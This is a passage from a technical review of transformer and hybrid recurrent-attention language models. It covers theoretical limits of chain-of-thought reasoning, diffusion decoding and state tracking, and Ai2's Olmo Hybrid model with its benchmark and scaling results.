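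*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by simulating the computer directly. The chain of thought lists each change to memory as an address and a value, and attention finds the latest value for an address. Each step takes a number of tokens proportional to the number of bits in a memory word, or to the square of that number if the program multiplies. Ignoring constant factors, sorting 1,000 items takes about 140,000 tokens. This is close to the minimum, since writing a 14-bit word takes a number of tokens proportional to 14. The construction requires vectors that get longer with the input, a chain of thought made of vectors instead of tokens, or one added linear RNN layer.

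Long chains also take up context. Brösamle and Eckstein analyse models that regularly summarise their work and continue from the summary alone, so the context grows with the memory the computation needs, not with its running time. This also removes a limit on what the model can compute. Zhou and Lu (2026) point out in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* that a standard transformer that keeps its full history in a context of polynomial length can solve only problems in P.

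To test their theory, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a search algorithm on hard Sudokus. Six-layer models learned it well with summaries, but without them they failed on chains approaching 16,384 tokens. Using eight layers fixed this, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. A 12-layer model with summaries, trained on puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96% of test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, each of which needed 1 million to 9 million tokens. The algorithm uses the same amount of memory for easy and hard Sudokus, so models may not generalise this way on tasks that need more memory as they get harder.

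### How many tokens some problems need

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved that some chains cannot be much shorter. For transformers with unique hard attention, parity takes a number of tokens proportional to the length of the string. The proof extends Hahn's method of fixing input symbols:

1. Fix some of the input so that each vector computed from it depends on at most c of the remaining symbols.
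2. Each generated token can look up only one position per head in each layer. With L layers of H heads, fixing at most c × H × L more symbols per token is enough to determine every token in the chain.
3. If the number of tokens grows more slowly than n, most of the input is still free once the whole chain and its answer are determined. But for parity, flipping any free bit changes the correct answer.

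The argument shows that regular languages in AC0 need no chain of thought, while all others need one of linear length. Amiri and colleagues prove similar bounds for the middle digit of a product, the median of a list and reachability in a graph. For multiplying two n-digit numbers, they also construct a chain of about n log n tokens based on the Fourier transform, compared with n² tokens for the school method. A chain made only of dots could not solve parity at any polynomial length.

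Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity with strings of up to 500 bits. The models still succeeded when the chain gave only every second or third intermediate result, but not when it skipped many more. This fits the theorem, which allows a chain to be shorter by a constant factor.

The bounds hold only for the worst case and for unique hard attention. They cannot extend to all transformers, since transformers with softmax attention can be constructed to recognise parity without any extra tokens, though training does not seem to produce them. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some more realistic model can learn chains of less than linear length.

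### Recurrent networks with the same tokens

Recurrent networks gain much less from a chain of thought if their state is small. An RNN's state after reading the input determines everything it will write, so an RNN whose state has a fixed number of bits recognises only regular languages, however many tokens it generates.

RNNs face the same recall limit here as in copying. In the Turing machine simulation, a transformer looks up the symbol last written in a cell, while an RNN has to keep the whole tape in its state. Writing the symbols out as text doesn't help if the RNN cannot retrieve them later. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (2024) identifies retrieval from the context as the key bottleneck. Adding an attention layer would make this retrieval possible, and one of the simulations of ordinary computers described above uses a model with both recurrent and attention layers.

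### Writing many tokens at once

Generating one token per pass is slow, so some language models fill in several at a time. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of placeholders, called masks, and replaces some of them with tokens in each round. Tokens chosen in the same round cannot depend on one another's final values. If the model writes 1,000 tokens in 10 rounds, it performs 10 sequential passes instead of 1,000. Svete and colleagues therefore group text diffusion, which Svete and Sabharwal studied in 2026, with blank tokens as a way to add parallel computation.

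*LED* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that masked diffusion models stay in TC0 if they use about log n steps and fill in blocks of constant size. Such a model writes only about log n tokens, so a circuit can again try every possible chain. Larger blocks make the limit less severe. If a model could fill 1,000 new positions per round, it could run the scan for 1,000 swaps in the shell game in about 10 rounds, writing each round's results into those positions. But R rounds still amount to a circuit whose depth is proportional to R, so a model with polylogarithmically many rounds cannot solve P-complete problems unless NC = P.

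A masked diffusion model also cannot change a token once it has generated it. Zhou and colleagues compare it with uniform diffusion models, which can rewrite any token, and prove that uniform models can solve every problem in NC1 with a workspace of constant size. However, that proof allows polynomially many steps, while the limit on masked models applies to only about log n steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from rewriting.

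Zhou and colleagues' own design, LED, adds a draft that the model can revise several times before it commits to any tokens. Across eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science, LED scored 11.4 points higher on average than standard masked training with one base model and 7.7 points higher with another. LED uses more computation per step, which may account for part of the gain.

### The serial scaling hypothesis

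The serial scaling hypothesis is that progress on many hard problems depends on how much computation a model does in sequence, and that more parallel computation cannot make up for too few sequential steps. The theory supports this for P-complete problems if NC ≠ P, which nobody has proved. Even then, the theory concerns exact answers on the hardest inputs, and typical inputs may have shortcuts.

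It is also hard to tell which tasks are inherently sequential. A parallel scan solves the shell game in about log n rounds, even though the game looks sequential. A task can also require a long chain of thought without being inherently sequential. For example, parity is easy to compute in parallel, but transformers with unique hard attention need a long chain for it because of how they read the input.

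A short chain can also involve many sequential steps that are not written out. Zhou and Lu construct a looped transformer that repeats its layers L times before writing each token. It needs 1/L as many tokens as an earlier simulation of a Turing machine, and a context 1/L as long, because each token covers L steps. The construction assumes that suitable vectors for the input are already in the attention cache, and Zhou and Lu did not test it on trained models. They suspect such a model would be hard to train with a large L, because predicting the next token gives no direct feedback on the steps in between.

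## Olmo Hybrid: a language model built on these results

In March 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter language model with both recurrent and attention layers. Ai2 trained it on 6 trillion tokens. Three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, a linear RNN, and the fourth uses attention. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the model with Olmo 3 7B, a transformer that Ai2 trained in almost the same way.

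In Olmo 3, three of every four layers use sliding-window attention, which reaches only the most recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces only these layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, so it loses no long-range attention. Gated DeltaNet works like DeltaNet but also multiplies the old state by a number between 0 and 1 at each step, so old information can fade. Ai2's version allows negative eigenvalues, which let a layer swap two entries of its state.

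The two models are closely but not perfectly matched. Olmo Hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion. To make the training speeds comparable, the researchers removed two of the 32 heads. They also used a newer mix of training data and a different learning-rate schedule. Early trials with the old data showed similar trends.

### Why mix the two kinds of layer

Merrill and colleagues start from the principle that a network should be able to represent as many realistic problems as possible, provided that it still trains reliably and in parallel. They argue that the extra expressivity should do little harm because deep networks seem to favour simple solutions even without the restrictions traditionally recommended to stop a model from fitting noise.

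Parallelism limits how far this principle can go, since a network that solved every problem in P in one pass could not run efficiently in parallel unless NC = P. Linear RNNs that can track state are nearly as parallelizable as transformers but are poor at exact recall, which attention layers can provide.

### Swapping variables, then reading a list

A hybrid can also solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. Merrill and colleagues' example is state-based recall, which can come up when a model predicts the result of a program:

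```
bits = [0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0]
a, b, c, d, e = 3, 0, 5, 2, 4
a, c = c, a
c, e = e, c
a, c = c, a
assert bits[a] == ?
```

Each variable points to a place in the list, counting from 0. The next three lines swap variables, and the model has to predict the bit that `a` points to at the end.

| After | Pointers a, b, c, d, e | Bits at those places |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 0, 5, 2, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
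| Swap a and c | 5, 0, 3, 2, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Swap c and e | 5, 0, 4, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Swap a and c | 4, 0, 5, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 |

The layers can come in either order, and both orders give 1. If the recurrent layers come first, they apply the swaps to the pointers, and attention then looks up place 4. If attention comes first, it looks up all five bits, and the recurrent layers then apply the swaps to the bits.

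A transformer alone would have to solve the shell game. If the list's only 1 is at the position c initially points to, the answer shows whether a ends up with c's original pointer. No fixed-depth transformer with log precision can work this out for arbitrarily many swaps unless TC0 = NC1.

An RNN alone would have to store the whole list, because it reads the list before it knows which bit it will need. With log precision, its state is too small to hold a long list, so this limit does not depend on a conjecture. If the list came last, however, an RNN could keep the pointers in its state and count to the right place.

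The construction assumes log precision and average hard attention. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves a similar advantage for hybrids with constant precision. That proof does not depend on a conjecture, and it holds even if the models can write a logarithmic-length chain of thought.

### Blank tokens and NC1

Padded transformers of fixed depth stay within TC0. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid with polynomially many blank tokens can recognise every language in NC1:

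1. By Barrington's theorem, any problem in NC1 translates into a shell game with five objects. For an input of length n, it has at most nᵏ swaps for some fixed k.
2. The input includes a blank token for each swap. Attention layers work out which swap each token stands for.
3. Gated DeltaNet layers carry out the swaps in order.

A hybrid padded with nᵏ blank tokens (10,000 for an input of 100 symbols if k is 2) can evaluate any Boolean formula, which a padded transformer cannot do unless TC0 = NC1. A log-precision RNN can't do it either if each operation is written before its inputs, because it would have to store more of the formula than its memory can hold. Padding hardly enlarges that memory, since log(nᵏ) is only k times log n. It is an open question whether a hybrid can evaluate formulas without padding.

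### Tests on small networks

Merrill and colleagues trained four-layer networks on short programs like the one above. Their hybrid had three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. The table shows the accuracy of the best run with 128 updates, a list of 128 bits, or both.

| Network | State tracking | Recall | State-based recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 23% | 96% | 54% |
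| Gated DeltaNet | 100% | 68% | 64% |
| Hybrid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hybrid without negative eigenvalues | 36% | 100% | 57% |
| Guessing | 20% | 50% | 50% |

The pattern agrees with the theory, but expressivity cannot explain all of it. The transformer scored only 51% on state tracking with four updates, although four layers should be enough to apply four updates one at a time. The recurrent network also failed, although 128 bits would easily fit into its state. Training probably contributed to both failures.

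### Results at 7 billion parameters

During pretraining, Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, with 49% fewer tokens, and matched its loss on web text with 35% fewer. Savings measured in tokens can make small differences in loss look large, because loss falls slowly late in training. The final average losses were 2.14 for Olmo Hybrid and 2.17 for Olmo 3.

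At the end of pretraining, Olmo Hybrid was better at mathematics and multiple-choice questions but worse at code and general question answering. After mid-training, a shorter phase on selected data, it was ahead in all five areas.

| Area | Olmo 3, pretraining | Hybrid, pretraining | Olmo 3, mid-training | Hybrid, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
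| Science multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Other multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The gains after mid-training may not come entirely from the architecture. The researchers also doubled the batch size and followed the recipe of the larger Olmo 3 32B, which merges the results of two runs and uses lightly filtered data. On tests that Ai2 had not used while developing Olmo 3, the final hybrid gained 4.5 points on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but lost about a point on a coding test.

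RULER measures how well a model uses long texts. At 64,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored 70.9 and Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 when both used YaRN, a method that extends a model's context by rescaling the position encodings. The released version of Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0, but it uses DroPE, which removes the position encodings from the attention layers. Merrill and colleagues suggest that DroPE suits hybrids because their recurrent layers already convey the order of the tokens. They report no result for Olmo 3 with DroPE, so it is unclear how much of the extra 8.1 points depends on the hybrid design. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored 95.8 and the hybrid with YaRN scored 92.8.

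The advantage was less consistent after further training to follow instructions and reason. After training on long reasoning examples, Olmo Hybrid led by 5.6 points on MMLU but trailed by 2.4 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Nathan Lambert, who led this stage, suggests in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that the hybrid may need different training examples. The software for running hybrids was also immature. Small rounding errors seemed to build up in the recurrent state, and the settings that prevented this cancelled the hybrid's speed advantage at first, though later improvements recovered much of the lost speed.

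### From expressivity to scaling

Few questions on MMLU require a model to follow 100 swaps, so it isn't obvious why the ability to do so would improve the score. Merrill and colleagues first checked whether hybrids learn more efficiently in general. They trained transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, using the same data for all three. They then fitted a standard formula for the loss:

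L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. A lower B means a model needs less data to reach the same loss. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

When the exponents could vary, however, the intervals for all the coefficients overlapped, as Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) also acknowledges. Under this fit, a transformer would need an estimated 1.68 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 7 billion parameters and 1.89 times as many at 70 billion. The interval for the 7-billion estimate runs from 0.91 to 3.47, which includes 1, the value at which the hybrid saves no tokens.

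Despite the hybrid's lower B, the fixed-exponent estimates of E, A and B give almost the same loss for both architectures at 7 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, because the hybrid's estimated E is slightly higher. The fit with free exponents predicted the actual losses of both 7B models to within 0.3%. The evidence that the hybrid scales better is therefore good at the sizes tested, but projections to larger models are uncertain.

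To connect scaling with expressivity, Merrill and colleagues extend a 2023 theory by Michaud and colleagues, in which language modelling consists of many separate tasks, a few common and most rare. A model learns a task once it has seen enough examples of it, so more data lets it learn rarer tasks. Merrill and colleagues add that an architecture can express only some of the tasks. The model either approximates the others with something like a large look-up table, which takes more examples and parameters, or never fully learns them. Under this theory, a more expressive architecture has a lower loss for any amount of data. It can also use the parameters it saves on one task for others, so it can improve even on tasks that a less expressive architecture can express.

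The theory can produce the measured difference in B, but only under strong assumptions. Suppose a hybrid can express every task, a transformer cannot express 10% of them, and both can eventually learn all of them equally well. With an exponent of 0.22, the transformer would need about 50 times as many examples for each task it can't express. If it could express all but 1% of tasks, it would need about 180,000 times as many. Nobody has measured how many tasks in ordinary text a transformer can't express. Merrill and colleagues present the theory as a plausible explanation and caution against relying on its exact numbers.

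### Rival explanations

One of their own experiments counts against the expressivity explanation. They trained hybrids with and without negative eigenvalues and measured their loss in bits per byte (lower is better) on mathematics, code and question answering.

| Network | About 760M parameters | About 1B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet alone | 0.722 | 0.677 |
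| Hybrid with negative eigenvalues | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Hybrid without negative eigenvalues | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| Hybrid with Mamba2 | 0.732 | 0.698 |

Removing negative eigenvalues ruined state tracking in the small networks but made almost no difference here. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory, though they note that Gated DeltaNet might still be able to solve some NC1-complete problems without negative eigenvalues. The Mamba2 hybrid's result at 1 billion parameters fits their explanation better, because the model is limited to TC0 and did worse than the transformer. At 760 million parameters, however, it did better than the transformer despite the same limit.

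Hybrids might instead learn better because their training is more stable. During training, the size of Olmo 3's updates spiked more and more often, while Olmo Hybrid's did not. The Gated DeltaNet layers also contain short convolutions, which mix each token with the three before it. This might help too, since Li and Cotterell found that transformers with both local and global attention predicted text better than those with global attention alone.

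*Physics of Language Models* (2026) proposes another division of labour, in which linear recurrent layers are good at storing knowledge and at skills that need very little context, while attention is needed to recall anything more than a few hundred tokens back. This would fit the hybrid's gains on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, even if the recurrent layers do not track complicated states.

### Which tokens the hybrid predicts better

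In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) looked for the source of the hybrid's advantage by giving both 7B models the same texts and comparing their predictions of each token. The hybrid gave the correct token about 3.9% more probability on average for content words, such as nouns and verbs, and about 2.4% more for function words, such as "the" and "of". Its advantage was larger for opening brackets than for closing ones in all seven kinds of text, including prose, Python and HTML, but it almost disappeared for long repeated phrases.

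Li and Merrill offer an explanation for this, which they label speculative. Attention can already find the matching opening bracket or the earlier copy of a phrase, so a recurrent layer adds little. The choice of a noun is much more open and can depend on who has done what so far in the text, which the recurrent layers may help to track.

In controlled tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which of two people had a given role or attribute, while the transformer was better at closing brackets. The first result does not clearly support the theory of state tracking, because the text assigns each attribute once and never changes it. That makes the task closer to associative recall, which attention should do well.

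The pattern also appeared in an older pair of NVIDIA models, a transformer and a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers. Fixed-depth networks of both kinds are in TC0, so the pattern does not require the extra power that Gated DeltaNet can provide. But the two models differ in several other ways, including their position encodings, so the comparison does not show that recurrence caused the pattern.

The type of word, its frequency and the other features Li and Merrill measured explain only about 0.2% of the variation in the gap across individual tokens. Still, separating tokens by type can reveal differences that don't show up in the average loss. At 1 billion parameters, a pure Gated DeltaNet and a transformer had similar overall losses, but the recurrent model was better on content words that did not repeat earlier text and worse on repeated phrases.

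### Other released hybrids

Several other developers had released hybrids by early 2026, with quite different proportions of attention.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | Kimi DeltaNet | 25% of layers |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mamba-2 | 15% of layers |
| Nemotron-H | Mamba-2 | 8% of layers |
| Falcon H1 | Mamba-2 | Alongside recurrence in every layer |
| RecurrentGemma | Griffin | Local attention in about a third of layers |

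Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 also use Gated DeltaNet, and IBM's Granite 4 uses Mamba. The Qwen and Kimi models do not allow negative eigenvalues, and Mamba's multipliers are never negative. Olmo Hybrid does allow negative eigenvalues, the feature its theory of state tracking relies on most. In Merrill and colleagues' tests at 1 billion parameters, models with 25% attention layers had a slightly lower loss than those with 12.5% or 50%, but all three did better than the transformer.
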